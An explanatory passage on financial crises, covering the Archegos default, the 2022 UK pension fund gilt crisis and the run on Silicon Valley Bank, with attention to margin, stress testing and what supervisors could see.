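Each bank plans for a default by assuming that it will sell alone, over ten days, at an average of 10 per cent below the last price on which the client paid. It would then lose $200 million, which its $300 million of initial margin would cover. But if the client defaults, all six banks have to sell the same shares. Selling them all at the pace one bank had planned would take sixty days, and no bank wants to wait that long, so they sell faster and the price falls further. At an average of 30 per cent below the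 last price, each bank loses $600 million, and its margin covers half of that. If initial margin were 7.5 per cent, each bank's uncovered loss would be $450 million.

Banks often ask for extra margin on a concentrated position, but each bank can base it only on the part it sees. The Bank of England's *Shining a light on hidden leverage* (2025) points out that this gave Archegos a reason to spread its trades across banks, because it then paid less extra margin. Companies that all rely on one AI model could be in a similar position, each aware only of its own reliance on it.

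### What Credit Suisse knew

Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion, more than half the total. Its board hired the law firm Paul, Weiss to find out why, and the firm interviewed more than 80 people for Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021). The report says that Archegos probably deceived the bank, but it puts most of the blame on the bank's own managers. This finding is more believable because the bank was considering legal action against Archegos and so had a reason to blame its client's dishonesty.

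Until 2019 Archegos had deposited 15 to 25 per cent as margin on its swaps. It then asked for a lower rate, saying that another bank offered better terms, and Credit Suisse cut the rate to 7.5 per cent. The bank had some grounds for this at the time. Most of Archegos's swaps were then bets on falling prices, which partly offset the shares it held through the bank's ordinary margin loans. The combined margin was almost three times the estimated loss in a severe stress. Credit Suisse also kept the right to demand more margin if a position grew too large for the market in that share.

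By the end of February 2020 Archegos had switched to betting mainly on rising prices, so the low margin rate was no longer justified. Its positions regularly passed the size at which Credit Suisse could ask for more margin, but the bank never did. By September the average margin on the swaps had fallen to 5.9 per cent.

The bank had two limits on how much it might lose to Archegos. One was a $20 million limit on "potential exposure", an estimate of the largest loss from a default, ignoring the most unlikely cases. The estimate passed ten times the limit in April 2020 and reached almost $530 million in August. Staff paid little attention because the bank had changed how it calculated the estimate in January, and they no longer trusted the results for any client.

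The other limit, $250 million, applied to the estimated loss from Archegos in a stress scenario. On 22 July 2020 that estimate was $828 million. The business side then argued for replacing the usual scenario, "Severe Equity Crash", with a milder one called "Bad Week", and the risk department agreed. The estimated loss under the milder scenario was still nearly twice the limit.

Both limits gave a warning, but the scenarios made Archegos look safer than it was because they applied the same kind of shock across the whole market. Archegos had bets against broad share indices, some of them added at Credit Suisse's request. Those bets would help offset losses on its favourite stocks in a general crash, but would do little if only those stocks fell. The bank had not tested for a fall limited to those stocks, which is roughly what happened.

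Credit Suisse had already lost $214 million in March 2020 when the hedge fund Malachite defaulted. Like Archegos, Malachite had static margin and had exceeded its limits. The bank set up a committee to find similar clients. The committee discussed Archegos at its first meeting, in September 2020, but set no deadline for fixing the breaches and did not discuss it again for almost six months. In January 2021 the credit department lowered Archegos's rating and, in the same review, recommended raising its potential exposure limit to $50 million, although the bank's guidance for clients with the new rating was a maximum of $10 million.

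In February 2021 the bank's software engineers calculated that Archegos would owe another $3 billion if its swaps followed the same margin rules as its ordinary loans. The head of the unit managing risk within the business was a former sales manager who had looked after the Archegos account. The investigators found no evidence that he shared the $3 billion figure with the independent risk department. He asked instead for gentler rules, which would have required about $1.3 billion. The bank sent Archegos that proposal, and Archegos ignored it.

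### The last weeks

On 8 March the committee heard that Archegos had $20 billion of positions in the swap business, while the next largest client had $5 billion. It decided to move Archegos to the new margin rules within a couple of weeks. If there was no progress by the middle of the following week, the bank would ask for $250 million, a twelfth of the amount the engineers had calculated.

Between 11 and 19 March, Credit Suisse instead paid Archegos $2.4 billion. Archegos's contracts had not required it to keep this money at the bank, so the bank may have had no right to withhold it. But the bank had the right to call for more initial margin on three days' notice. If it had done so on the day of the committee's meeting, the margin would have been due on 11 March, just as Archegos began withdrawing. The $2.4 billion would have covered more than two-fifths of the eventual loss. On 12 March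 the bank also renewed $13 billion of Archegos's swaps for two more years, mostly at 7.5 per cent margin and apparently by mistake.

On 22 March shares in the media company ViacomCBS, Archegos's largest holding, fell 6.7 per cent, and they kept falling. Two days later another large holding, Tencent Music, fell 20 per cent. Credit Suisse prepared a margin call of $2.7 billion, and Archegos said it had no cash left to pay any of its banks. That evening the head of Credit Suisse's investment bank and the group's chief risk officer learned about the problem, and neither could remember having heard of Archegos before.

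On 25 March Archegos told its banks that it had $120 billion of gross positions and $9 billion to $10 billion of capital left. It asked them to wait while it sold gradually, but they refused. The banks would probably have lost less in total if they had all waited, but a bank that waited while others sold would have lost more. Credit Suisse declared a default the next morning, and two of the stocks fell more than 27 per cent that day as banks sold.

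The banks had reported losses of about $10.5 billion by April, according to ESMA. Those that were slow to sell lost the most. Credit Suisse had the largest loss, followed by Nomura with $2.9 billion, Morgan Stanley and UBS with $0.9 billion each, and Mitsubishi UFJ with $0.3 billion.

### Whether more information would have helped

There are two explanations of these losses, and they suggest different remedies. Breeden (2022), in *Risks from leverage*, a speech she gave as a senior Bank of England official, emphasised that no bank could see the total, so none could judge the risk properly. She wanted banks to demand to know a client's overall leverage, as mortgage lenders ask about other debts. By contrast, the Credit Suisse report says the bank's staff "had all the information necessary to appreciate the magnitude and urgency" of the danger.

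Both are right about different parts of the damage. Archegos's hidden total position helps explain how it grew so large and why prices fell so far when the banks sold. But it doesn't explain why Credit Suisse lost six times as much as Morgan Stanley, which couldn't see the total either. Some of the gap must come from how much business each bank did with Archegos and how soon it sold. The rest is harder to excuse, because Credit Suisse knew about its own concentrated positions, its thin margin and a year of breached limits.

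The bank even had evidence about the size of Archegos's total holdings. In December 2020 Archegos told the bank that its five largest holdings were worth 175 per cent of its capital. According to the bank's credit review the next month, Archegos would need between two weeks and a month to sell everything, though it had previously said a few days. In February the bank's credit analyst for Archegos warned colleagues that it probably held the same shares through other banks and might have to sell if they raised their margin requirements too. The risk department did not insist on finding out whether Archegos held the same shares elsewhere.

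A full view of Archegos's positions would have been most useful to a bank willing to act on it. At Credit Suisse, the business side rejected a demand for another $1 billion of margin as "pretty much asking them to move their business". The bank already had enough data to see that the margin was low, but its staff feared that a competitor would accept less. A supervisor with the same figures could have pressed every bank at once to demand more margin, so that Archegos could not have moved to one with lower requirements.

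### What the authorities could have seen

US regulators could see very little of Archegos's swaps. Banks did not have to report swaps on single shares to a central database until 8 November 2021, more than seven months after Archegos defaulted and eleven years after the Dodd-Frank Act called for such reporting.

European authorities had much more information. Since the 2008 crisis, EU law has required firms to report every derivative to a trade repository, a company that stores the records for regulators. ESMA later searched these records for Archegos and found hundreds of trades with eight firms in six banking groups. The records showed that Archegos's positions grew by about 180 per cent during 2020, and by another 365 per cent between mid-January and mid-March 2021. On 26 February, five stocks made up 80 per cent of its bets on rising prices. By 17 March, its position in one of them was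 35 times what it had been in August 2020.

ESMA's data on Archegos was incomplete, and it became more so three months before the collapse. Archegos did most of its reported trades through British banks, which stopped reporting to the EU system at the end of 2020, when Britain left the single market. The Bank of England received those records instead. They show that British-based firms' derivative exposure to Archegos reached about £40 billion (roughly $55 billion at the time) before the default. If that figure is comparable with the one Archegos gave its banks, almost half of its positions were in a single regulator's database. The Bank of England says Archegos was among the largest and fastest-growing names in its equity swap data.

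The Bank of England could also have acted. Credit Suisse held the Archegos swaps in its London subsidiaries, which the Bank's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervised. The PRA could have asked the subsidiaries about their margin without needing any power over a family office in New York.

*Hidden in Plain Sight*, by the derivatives industry's trade association, ISDA, uses Archegos to argue that regulators can already add up a client's exposures and watch for sudden growth. The argument suits ISDA's members, who would bear the cost of further reporting, but the records support it in the case of Archegos.

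They support it with hindsight, however, because ESMA knew which name to look for. A supervisor in February 2021 would have had to pick Archegos out of a database whose British version now receives about 100 million rows a day. The Bank of England has since built a tool that compares the size of each firm's positions with their growth over three months, and passes the outliers to supervisors. Archegos would presumably have stood out. But a fast-growing position may be harmless if the firm has hedged it elsewhere, and the Bank acknowledges that the tool can miss such hedges, as well as any trade that doesn't involve a British firm. The Bank has not published how many false alarms the tool produces, so it is unclear how likely supervisors would have been to follow up an alert about Archegos.

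Breeden compared Archegos with Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that nearly brought down several of its lenders in 1998. Each had borrowed from many banks, none of which knew how much it owed the others. This general weakness had been on record for more than twenty years when Archegos collapsed.

### Whether the collapse was systemic

ESMA says Archegos did not affect financial stability, because markets were calm and the banks had enough capital. No central bank bought assets or made emergency loans in response. A $10 billion loss is large for a few banks but small for the financial system. The stricter capital rules introduced after 2008 were meant to let banks survive this sort of mistake.

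Breeden grouped Archegos with the 2020 dash for cash and the 2022 crisis among British pension funds because of how its losses spread. An investor outside the regulatory perimeter passed losses directly to large banks at the centre of the system, and the forced sales pushed down prices for everyone else who held the shares. Both effects could do far more harm if several such investors failed at once, or if one failed when banks were already weak.

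ESMA's answer better describes what happened in March 2021, but it depends on the timing, which supervisors did not control. Had Archegos collapsed a year earlier, its banks would have been selling its shares during the dash for cash. Two years after the collapse, the Swiss government arranged for UBS to take over Credit Suisse. Archegos was one of several scandals and losses that had damaged confidence in Credit Suisse, so the takeover is weak evidence that the episode was systemic, but it suggests that the harm went beyond the bank's $5.5 billion loss.

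### Penalties, and the disclosure rule that the SEC dropped

Credit Suisse dismissed some employees and imposed financial penalties on several. In July 2023 the Federal Reserve fined UBS, the bank's new owner, $268.5 million for Credit Suisse's failures over Archegos, and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Credit Suisse's London subsidiaries £87 million.

A New York jury convicted Hwang of fraud and market manipulation in 2024. Prosecutors said he had lied to banks about his portfolio to borrow more, while his lawyer argued that the trading was legal. The judge sentenced him to 18 years in prison that November and estimated that up to nine institutions had lost more than $9 billion, according to News4JAX's *Archegos hedge fund founder Bill Hwang gets 18 years in prison* (2024). The firm's finance chief received eight years.

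Hwang applied for a presidential pardon in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Archegos’ Bill Hwang requests pardon for massive fraud that cost banks $12b*. The request and his appeal were still pending in January 2026. Reports disagree about whether he was in prison during this time. Law360's *USA v. HWANG* described him in December 2025 as serving his sentence, but Finance News Network's *Hwang Seeks Presidential Pardon After Fraud Conviction* said he was free on bail.

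The convictions were for lying and manipulation. Holding a huge position through swaps without telling the public was legal, and it still is. In December 2021 the SEC proposed a disclosure rule, since withdrawn. Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* explains that investors with large positions in swaps on shares or corporate debt would have had to report them to the SEC, which would have made the positions public. Every bank could then have seen roughly how much a client like Archegos had with the others. But rivals could also have seen it and traded against a fund that was trying to sell.

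The SEC never adopted the reporting rule. On 12 June 2025, under new leadership, it withdrew the proposal along with 13 others. *SEC Withdraws Gensler-Era Shareholder Proposal Rule* (Marcus, Tropp and colleagues, 2025) describes the withdrawal as part of a broad reversal of the previous chair's plans.

In July 2026 the SEC's staff confirmed that entering a standard cash-settled total return swap does not make an investor an owner of the shares for disclosure purposes. The swap is also not in itself evidence of a scheme to avoid disclosure, according to the guidance quoted in the National Law Review's *Three Important Developments in Section 16 Litigation*. US regulators can now look up such swaps in databases that began collecting them in November 2021, but a bank still has to ask its client about the client's swaps with other banks.

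## The UK pension fund and gilt crisis of September 2022

In September 2022, eighteen months after Archegos failed, many British pension schemes needed large amounts of cash in the same few days. They had invested in funds that borrowed to buy gilts (UK government bonds), and gilt prices fell faster than at any time in at least two decades. Unlike Archegos, which had concealed the size of its positions, the schemes had hidden nothing. The Bank of England had described their borrowing in a public report in 2018 and had tested whether large schemes could meet margin calls if interest rates jumped. It still had to buy gilts to stop a spiral of forced sales and falling prices.

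### Why pension schemes borrowed to buy gilts

A defined-benefit pension scheme promises its members a set income in retirement, and many of the payments are decades away. When long-term interest rates fall, the scheme needs more money today to meet those promises. Long-dated gilts gain value at the same time, so a scheme that owns enough of them is protected. But many schemes could not afford enough. More than 40 per cent were in deficit in August 2021, according to a letter of 5 October 2022 from the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability to the House of Commons Treasury Committee (Cunliffe, 2022). The trustees of a scheme in deficit also want to hold shares and other assets that may earn more than gilts, to help close the gap.

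Liability-driven investment (LDI) funds let a pension scheme hold assets that move in value with its promises, while leaving it money to invest for higher returns. They do this by holding gilts, often with leverage. Hall (2023), in *With leverage comes responsibility*, gives the example of a small scheme that has £150 but whose promises rise and fall in value like £200 of gilts. It puts £100 into an LDI fund, which borrows another £100 and buys £200 of gilts. The scheme invests its other £50 in assets that should earn more.

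*Financial Stability and Monetary Policy* (Wilkins, 2024) reports that British schemes had about £1.4 trillion in LDI strategies by the end of 2021. Hall and Wilkins sat on the Bank's FPC, so they were assessing their own committee's work.

Large schemes usually had their own account with an asset manager, known as a segregated mandate. These accounts made up about 85 per cent of the market and generally had leverage of two or three. Smaller schemes shared pooled funds, which held roughly £200 billion and had leverage of two to five, sometimes more. Lenders to a segregated account had some claim on the scheme's other assets, but a scheme in a pooled fund could lose only what it had put in. This limit protected small schemes, but it gave the fund's manager and lenders a reason to sell the fund's gilts before its capital ran out.

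### What a rise of 1.3 percentage points does to a fund

Under the rule of thumb for bond prices, gilts with a duration of 20 lose about 26 per cent of their value when yields rise by 1.3 percentage points. The table shows the effect on two funds that each hold £200 of gilts.

| £ | Leverage of two | Leverage of four |
|---|---|---|
| Gilts before the rise | 200 | 200 |
| Debt | 100 | 150 |
| Capital before the rise | 100 | 50 |
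| Gilts after the rise | 148 | 148 |
| Capital after the rise | 48 | −2 |
| Rise in yields that uses up all the capital | 2.5 points | 1.25 points |

The fund with leverage of two loses just over half its capital, and its leverage rises to about three. To get back to two, it must either sell £52 of gilts or get £26 from the pension scheme. The fund with leverage of four loses all its capital and owes its lenders £2 more than its gilts are worth. A more exact calculation puts the fall in gilt prices nearer 22 per cent, which would leave the second fund with about £6 of capital against £156 of gilts.

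Actual losses were in this range or worse. According to Wilkins, the price of thirty-year gilts had fallen by 24 per cent by 28 September. Thirty-year inflation-linked gilts, which many schemes held because pensions often rise with inflation, fell by 38 per cent.

The scheme may be no poorer. In Hall's example, the value of the promises also falls from £200 to £148. If the other assets keep their value, the scheme has £98 against promises of £148, so its shortfall is still £50. But it has to find £26 in cash at short notice.

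A scheme that used leverage of four would have put £50 into the fund and £100 into other assets. If the fund closes, the scheme has £100 left against promises of £148, a shortfall of £48 that looks tolerable. But it no longer owns the gilts that protected it. If yields return to where they started, its promises are worth £200 again and its shortfall has roughly doubled to £100. This was a real danger, because the thirty-year yield fell by more than a percentage point on the day the Bank stepped in.

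Pension schemes as a group became better funded on paper during 2022. In another speech, Breeden cites figures showing that the value of the pensions they had promised fell by 36 per cent between the end of 2021 and the end of September 2022, while their assets fell by only 20 per cent.

### From a phone call to a rescue in five days

On Thursday 22 September the Bank raised its interest rate by half a percentage point and said it would start selling gilts it had bought in earlier years. Long-dated gilt yields rose by about 20 basis points. The next day the Chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced a "growth plan" that included tax cuts, but did not say how he would fund them. MPs later put the cuts at £45 billion. Long-dated yields rose another 30 basis points, the pound fell about 4 per cent against the dollar, and LDI managers raised their first concerns with the Bank.

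Kwarteng said on television that Sunday that more tax cuts would follow. On Monday the thirty-year yield rose by around 50 basis points. By the evening, LDI managers' warnings implied that they would soon have to sell at least £50 billion of long-dated gilts, in a market that traded about £12 billion a day. Andrew Hauser, the Bank's head of markets, told MPs that he was in back-to-back calls that evening with LDI firms whose staff expected to be up all night listing the gilts they would sell in the morning (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2022).

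On Tuesday morning the thirty-year yield fell 20 basis points, and the Bank heard that a more orderly sale might be possible. By the evening the yield had risen 67 basis points from its morning level. Several managers now told the Bank that multiple funds would probably run out of capital and have to start winding up the next day. The banks that had lent to those funds would then take the gilts and probably sell them too.

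Bank staff worked through the night, and on Wednesday 28 September the FPC recommended action. Late that morning the Bank announced that it would buy up to £5 billion of long-dated gilts every weekday until 14 October. The Treasury agreed to cover any losses.

Cunliffe told MPs that the thirty-year gilt yield rose by about 130 basis points over three working days, and by 160 over five days, before the Bank intervened.

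The Bank bought only at prices below normal market levels, so that funds would sell to it only if they had to. In the first six auctions, it bought £3.7 billion of the £10.4 billion of gilts offered. But many funds were still waiting to hear how much cash their schemes could send, so they expected to do most of their selling in the final week. On 10 October, yields on thirty-year inflation-linked gilts, which the Bank was not yet buying, rose by more than 60 basis points. The Bank doubled its daily limit that morning and the next day began buying inflation-linked gilts for the first time. In a second letter, dated 18 October, Cunliffe (2022) reported that the Bank had bought £12.1 billion of conventional gilts and £7.2 billion of inflation-linked gilts, or £19.3 billion in all.

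The Bank stopped buying on 14 October, as announced, and had sold all the gilts by 12 January 2023. It spent far less than the Federal Reserve had in March 2020. One likely reason is that the sellers in 2022 mostly needed time to collect money from their own investors, whereas in 2020 investors around the world wanted cash at once.

The damage had already reached households. The rate on two-year interest rate swaps, which lenders use to price mortgages, rose to 6 per cent. According to Wilkins, lenders withdrew about 40 per cent of mortgage deals after the tax announcement.

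### Why schemes with enough money could not pay in time

Schemes generally wanted to keep their LDI funds going, because the funds protected them and higher rates had improved their finances. But managers of pooled funds typically gave them one week, sometimes two, to pay in new capital, and yields had risen by 130 basis points in three working days. A small scheme had to decide what to sell, sell it and send the fund the cash, and a pooled fund had to wait for many schemes at once. Limited liability also meant that a scheme could choose not to pay.

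Hall traces part of the problem to how the schemes' trustees thought about these investments. He describes trustees who follow the performance of their shares at regular meetings but pay little attention to the LDI fund, which a consultant has told them is safe. The funds based their cash buffers on past price moves and assumed that schemes could refill them quickly. Few people seem to have checked whether a small scheme could do so.

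Hall is more forgiving about the first four days than about what followed. The Bank's purchases gave schemes thirteen trading days in fairly stable conditions, yet funds sold large amounts of long-dated gilts on the last day. Hall says these funds sold purely because the schemes could not deliver the money or the funds could not process it. That is probably true of many pooled funds, but the evidence does not show that it explains all the late sales. Cunliffe wrote in his second letter that some schemes with segregated accounts were changing their minds about how much protection they wanted, so some of the sales may have been deliberate.

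Wilkins reports that pension schemes and LDI funds eventually sold £37 billion of gilts and raised an estimated £33 billion from other assets and cash. So most of the money existed, but in September it was not where the funds needed it.

### How far forced selling explains the fall

Funds completed less than £5 billion of gilt sales before the Bank intervened, according to Wilkins. That is under half a normal day's trading in long-dated gilts. Prices seem to have fallen so much partly because potential buyers could see much larger sales coming. Hall argues that other investors had very little reason to buy once they understood that pension funds would have to sell. Investors could also expect the government to issue more gilts to pay for the tax cuts.

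Pension schemes and LDI funds were the largest holders and usual buyers of long-dated inflation-linked gilts, so when they had to sell, there was almost no one else to buy. Dutch pension funds faced similar margin calls without disrupting their bond market. They had less leverage, a wider range of bonds and a smaller share of the market, although yields also rose less there.

In the best available estimate of the effect on prices, Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker (2024), whose research Wilkins cites, found that forced sales by LDI funds pushed gilt prices down by roughly 10 per cent, nearly half of the total fall. Firms with larger repo and swap positions before the crisis also sold more during it, as one would expect if margin calls were driving the sales. Both findings fit the Bank's account of a forced-sale spiral, but the price estimate leaves the rest of the fall to other causes, above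 all the government's plan.

The later recovery in gilt prices does not help to separate these causes. By 17 October the thirty-year gilt yield was only 60 basis points above its 22 September level, compared with increases of 35 basis points in the United States and 42 in Germany. By then LDI funds had more capital and the government had reversed several of its tax measures, so either change could have contributed to the recovery.

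A supervisor relying on trading records would have seen only a small volume of completed sales until it was almost too late to act. The Bank of England learned what was about to happen because fund managers telephoned.

### What the Bank examined in 2018

In 2017 the FPC asked for a study of leverage outside the banks, which the Bank of England (2018) published as a chapter of its November *Financial Stability Report*. The chapter accurately described LDI borrowing, in which schemes in deficit used their gilts as collateral to borrow cash and buy more gilts. It also showed that pension funds owed more in gilt repo than any other group of non-banks.

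The Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority also ran a stress test of 103 non-banks with total assets of about £1.8 trillion, including insurers, investment funds, hedge funds and the pension schemes that used derivatives most. They compared each firm's liquid assets with the variation margin it would owe on its interest rate derivatives if rates rose instantly by 25, 50 or 100 basis points. A 100 basis point rise produced a total shortfall of £1.43 billion, or 9 per cent of the margin calls. The Bank concluded that such calls did not appear to pose a major systemic risk at the time.

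The Bank justified its choice of shock by noting that ten-year swap rates had not risen by 100 basis points in a day, or even a week, since 1990. It also assumed that firms would do nothing to reduce their positions, and called this assumption very conservative.

The Bank described its analysis as partial because it covered only British firms and did not include demands for more collateral on repo loans. It said that supervisors did not receive enough data to measure the risk and that pension funds might not be paying enough attention to their need for cash. It asked for more comprehensive monitoring and said that authorities should consider further action if the risk became systemic.

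In 2017 the retailer Next also warned the Bank's agents, who collect information from businesses, that higher interest rates could leave LDI funds short of cash and force them to sell assets. Next's representative thought the risk was relatively low, according to Cunliffe's second letter.

Four years before the crisis, the Bank of England had named the investors, the asset and the type of borrowing involved. This weakness was therefore on record in more detail than those behind the dash for cash or Archegos.

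### Whether a harsher test would have been enough

Cunliffe's defence is that nobody could reasonably have tested for what happened. Before September 2022, the largest one-day rise in the thirty-year yield, in data going back to 2000, was 29 basis points. Then the yield had two one-day rises of more than 35 basis points within days. The four-day rise was more than twice the previous record, set during the dash for cash, and more than three times any other. LDI managers had made the same judgement as the Bank and typically held enough to cover a rise of about 100 basis points.

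At the hearing on 19 October, MPs pressed the Bank on the age and severity of its test. Harriett Baldwin asked whether the Bank should have updated the 2018 exercise before it started selling gilts. Breeden replied that the Bank had just launched a test of banks and would review non-banks next. Baldwin also brought up the bond market crash of 1994 and asked whether the Bank needed to revise its view of how far prices could move when central banks were raising rates.

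The criticism that the test was out of date is fair. It used positions from October 2017, when interest rates were very low. The thirty-year gilt yield began 2022 at about 1.2 per cent and had been climbing for months, so there was good reason to revisit the test before September. On severity, the Bank's figures since 2000 come mostly from a period of falling yields, but its longer record of swap rates includes 1994 and still shows no weekly rise of 100 basis points. Testing a larger shock would have been a reasonable precaution, but past data alone would not have suggested it.

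A larger shock would still have missed most of the problem, because the test did not include repo, which Wilkins says was the biggest source of the margin calls. The test's shortfall of £1.43 billion was 9 per cent of total margin calls, so a rise of 100 basis points implied calls of about £16 billion. Margin calls grow roughly in line with the rise in rates, so a rise of 160 basis points would have implied about £25 billion. The actual calls on pension schemes and LDI funds between 23 and 28 September came to an estimated £66 billion, though the comparison is rough because the firms and their positions were not the same.

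The test also left out pooled funds, as Wilkins points out, and so assumed that investors could move money quickly. It counted gilts as liquid assets that firms could use to meet many of their margin calls. It measured the effect of forced sales by how much the corporate bond market could absorb, but the assets that funds could not sell in September 2022 were gilts.

A deeper problem with the defence that the shock was unprecedented is that the funds' own selling caused part of it. If forced selling caused nearly half of the fall in prices, and a similar share of the rise in yields, the news alone would have raised the thirty-year yield by roughly 70 to 85 basis points, less than the 100 the Bank had tested. The rest came from the funds' selling and from buyers who stayed away because they expected it. Funds also start to sell before their capital runs out, so a shock within the tested range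 could begin a spiral that took yields beyond it. A test that treats the rise in yields as given, and only measures whether each firm can pay, cannot detect such a spiral.

Cunliffe's defence is much stronger on the tax announcement that triggered the crisis. Rushanara Ali, another MP, asked whether the Bank should add "Government stupidity" to its stress tests. He replied that the tests measure whether firms could cope with a shock, whatever its cause. The Treasury had not given the Bank its usual briefing before the announcement, and Cunliffe doubted that the Bank would have foreseen such a fast reaction even with more warning. That seems right, but the Bank could have asked for larger buffers without foreseeing the reaction.

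### Who could have acted

No single authority oversaw the whole arrangement. The Pensions Regulator supervised the pension schemes, and the Financial Conduct Authority supervised the managers of the liability-driven investment (LDI) funds. Most of the funds were based abroad, many in Ireland, where the Central Bank of Ireland was responsible for them. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority supervised the banks that lent to the funds. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee was supposed to consider the system as a whole, but it could not give orders to the schemes or the funds.

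This division shaped how each authority saw the risk. Rising yields helped a single scheme because they reduced the value of the pensions it had promised. The danger was visible only by adding up what all the schemes would have to sell. The Pensions Regulator was not responsible for the stability of the gilt market, and in 2023 the FPC recommended that the regulator be given a remit to consider financial stability.

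The 2018 findings reached senior policymakers. The FPC judged that the risk of forced sales "currently appeared limited" and decided not to recommend any change to the regulatory perimeter, according to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee* (2018). The assessment was on the agenda when the Governor and the Chancellor met on 12 December (*Record of the meeting between the Governor of the Bank of England*, 2018). In 2019 the Bank helped The Pensions Regulator survey schemes about their leverage. After the dash for cash, it told the regulator how pension funds had coped and what that implied for managing their cash.

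These steps were sensible, but they produced surveys and advice, and the funds' buffers were still too small in September 2022. The Bank could have acted more directly through the banks it supervised. If those banks had required more collateral for loans against gilts, even a fund in Dublin would have had to use less leverage. Such a requirement would have been hard to justify after the 2018 test found little risk, so that result may have done some harm, even though the Bank had listed the test's limits.

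Better data might have justified action. The Bank received records of individual repo and derivatives trades, but Breeden says these gave only a partial view of a fund's leverage. They did not connect a fund's borrowing with its investments, and they missed business done in other countries. Someone would also have had to ask how many days a small scheme would need to send cash, because the trade records could not show it.

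### The standard set in 2023

In March 2023 the FPC recommended that The Pensions Regulator set minimum resilience for the LDI funds in which schemes may invest. It said funds should hold enough to withstand a rise in yields of around 250 basis points, on top of what they need for day-to-day movements and other risks. Schemes should be able to deliver collateral within five days, and those that need longer should hold enough for a larger shock. The regulator then issued guidance to schemes.

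Under the rule of thumb, a rise of 250 basis points halves the price of gilts with a duration of 20. A fund with no other assets to draw on could survive that only if its leverage were below two, or about 2.6 on a more exact calculation. The standard therefore makes it very hard to keep the higher leverage of the old pooled funds, at least for long-dated gilts.

The five-day rule addresses a part of the crisis that the 2018 test missed, since a buffer has to last until new money arrives. The 250 basis point figure is easier to question because, although it is well above the 160 of September 2022, it was chosen after one crisis, and a fund may start selling long before its buffer runs out.

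The standard faced its first test within weeks, when the yield on thirty-year inflation-linked gilts rose by 82 basis points between the end of March and late May 2023. Funds had larger buffers than before and asked schemes for money much earlier, and Hall concluded that the standard was working broadly as intended. But the test was mild, because the rise was about half the size of the one in 2022 and took two months. In June, the Bank launched its first system-wide stress exercise to include non-banks.

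By August 2024, according to Wilkins, the Bank was also developing a facility to lend cash against gilts to pension funds, insurers and LDI funds during a crisis. The FPC prefers lending to buying gilts because lending puts less public money at risk and gives investors less reason to count on a rescue. Wilkins accepts that loans would not have been enough in 2022. A loan gives a fund cash but no new capital, and many of the pooled funds were about to run out of capital.

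## The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023

Less than six months after the gilt crisis, rising interest rates brought down Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a large American bank. It failed on 10 March 2023, two days after it announced a loss on its bonds. Unlike Archegos, SVB was squarely within the scope of regulation. A Federal Reserve team of about 20 people supervised it and had recorded many of its weaknesses.

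### Start-up deposits and long-dated bonds

SVB's customers were mostly technology and life-science companies and the venture capital funds that invested in them. A start-up typically raises a large sum from investors, puts it in the bank and spends it over months or years. SVB therefore had large deposits from companies that didn't need to borrow much. In 2009 its deposits were already more than twice its loans, according to *Failure of SVB Oversight* (Rosengren and Comati, 2026), co-written by Eric Rosengren, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston.

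The bank invested much of the difference in government-backed mortgage bonds. These carried almost no risk of default, but because of their long duration, their prices would fall steeply if interest rates rose. Depositors could withdraw most of their money on any day.

SVB tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, when interest rates were very low and investors were pouring money into start-ups, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its April 2023 review. At the end of 2022 the bank had $209 billion in assets and $175.4 billion in deposits (Europa Press' *La Fed concluye que debió detectar vulnerabilidades en Silicon Valley Bank*). About 94 per cent of the deposits were uninsured because they exceeded the federal insurance limit of $250,000 per depositor. The chairman of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) told senators that the ten largest depositors held $13.3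 billion (Fortune, 2023).

The Federal Reserve raised its interest rate from near zero in March 2022 to more than 4.5 per cent in February 2023. The increase reduced the value of SVB's bonds and made it harder for its customers to raise money, so they spent their deposits. Rosengren and Comati put net client outflows in 2022 at $49 billion.

SVB had breached its own limit on long-term interest rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 its managers dealt with the breach by assuming that deposits would stay longer. Around the same time, they removed hedges that would have gained value as rates rose. Senior managers' pay depended on short-term earnings and share returns, not on any measure of risk.

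### Losses that did not count

US accounting rules let a bank put bonds in one of two categories. Bonds that are "available for sale" appear on the balance sheet at their market price. If the bank says it will keep a bond until repayment, it can classify the bond as "held to maturity" and record it at roughly what it cost. Any fall in the bond's market price then appears only in a note to the accounts.

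There is a case for this treatment when the owner never has to sell, because a government-backed bond pays in full at maturity even if its price falls before then. SVB could not be sure that it would never have to sell. It moved $5.4 billion of bonds into the held-to-maturity category in 2014, and about four-fifths of its securities were in that category when it failed. Selling some of them would have forced the bank to record the rest at market prices. Rosengren and Comati point out that this made the bonds a poor source of cash, although they were easy to sell.

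Even the losses on bonds available for sale did not reduce SVB's regulatory capital, because rules adopted in 2019 let banks of its size leave them out.

An example with invented figures shows why depositors might care about a loss that a bank does not report. A bank has $10 of cash and bonds that cost $90, and it owes depositors $92, so it reports capital of $8. If interest rates rise and the market value of the bonds falls to $80, the bank still reports capital of $8, but if it sold everything it would have only $90 to repay $92.

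| Deposits withdrawn | Deposits left | Market value of assets left | Loss to remaining depositors if the bank closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $92 | $90 | 2 per cent |
| $50 | $42 | $40 | 5 per cent |
| $80 | $12 | $10 | 17 per cent |

Depositors who withdraw early get all their money, which leaves fewer people to share the same $2 loss. If nobody withdraws, the bank can hold the bonds until they pay in full, and there may be no loss. Uninsured depositors therefore have to guess what the others will do, while insured depositors can ignore the question.

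### From a bond loss to a run

On Wednesday 8 March SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion, or about 9%. It planned to raise $2.25 billion of new capital and to borrow more.

The announcement was meant to show that the bank was fixing its finances. But the sale meant that a loss which had not affected the bank's earnings or regulatory capital now reduced both. It also gave people reason to ask what the remaining bonds were worth, since most were recorded at cost. The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* reports that a later review found the unrealised losses were larger than the bank's capital.

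Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the next day. Together, that was about 85 per cent of the bank's deposits. Washington Mutual lost $19 billion in deposits over 16 days before it failed in 2008, so SVB's outflow on 9 March was more than thirty times Washington Mutual's daily average.

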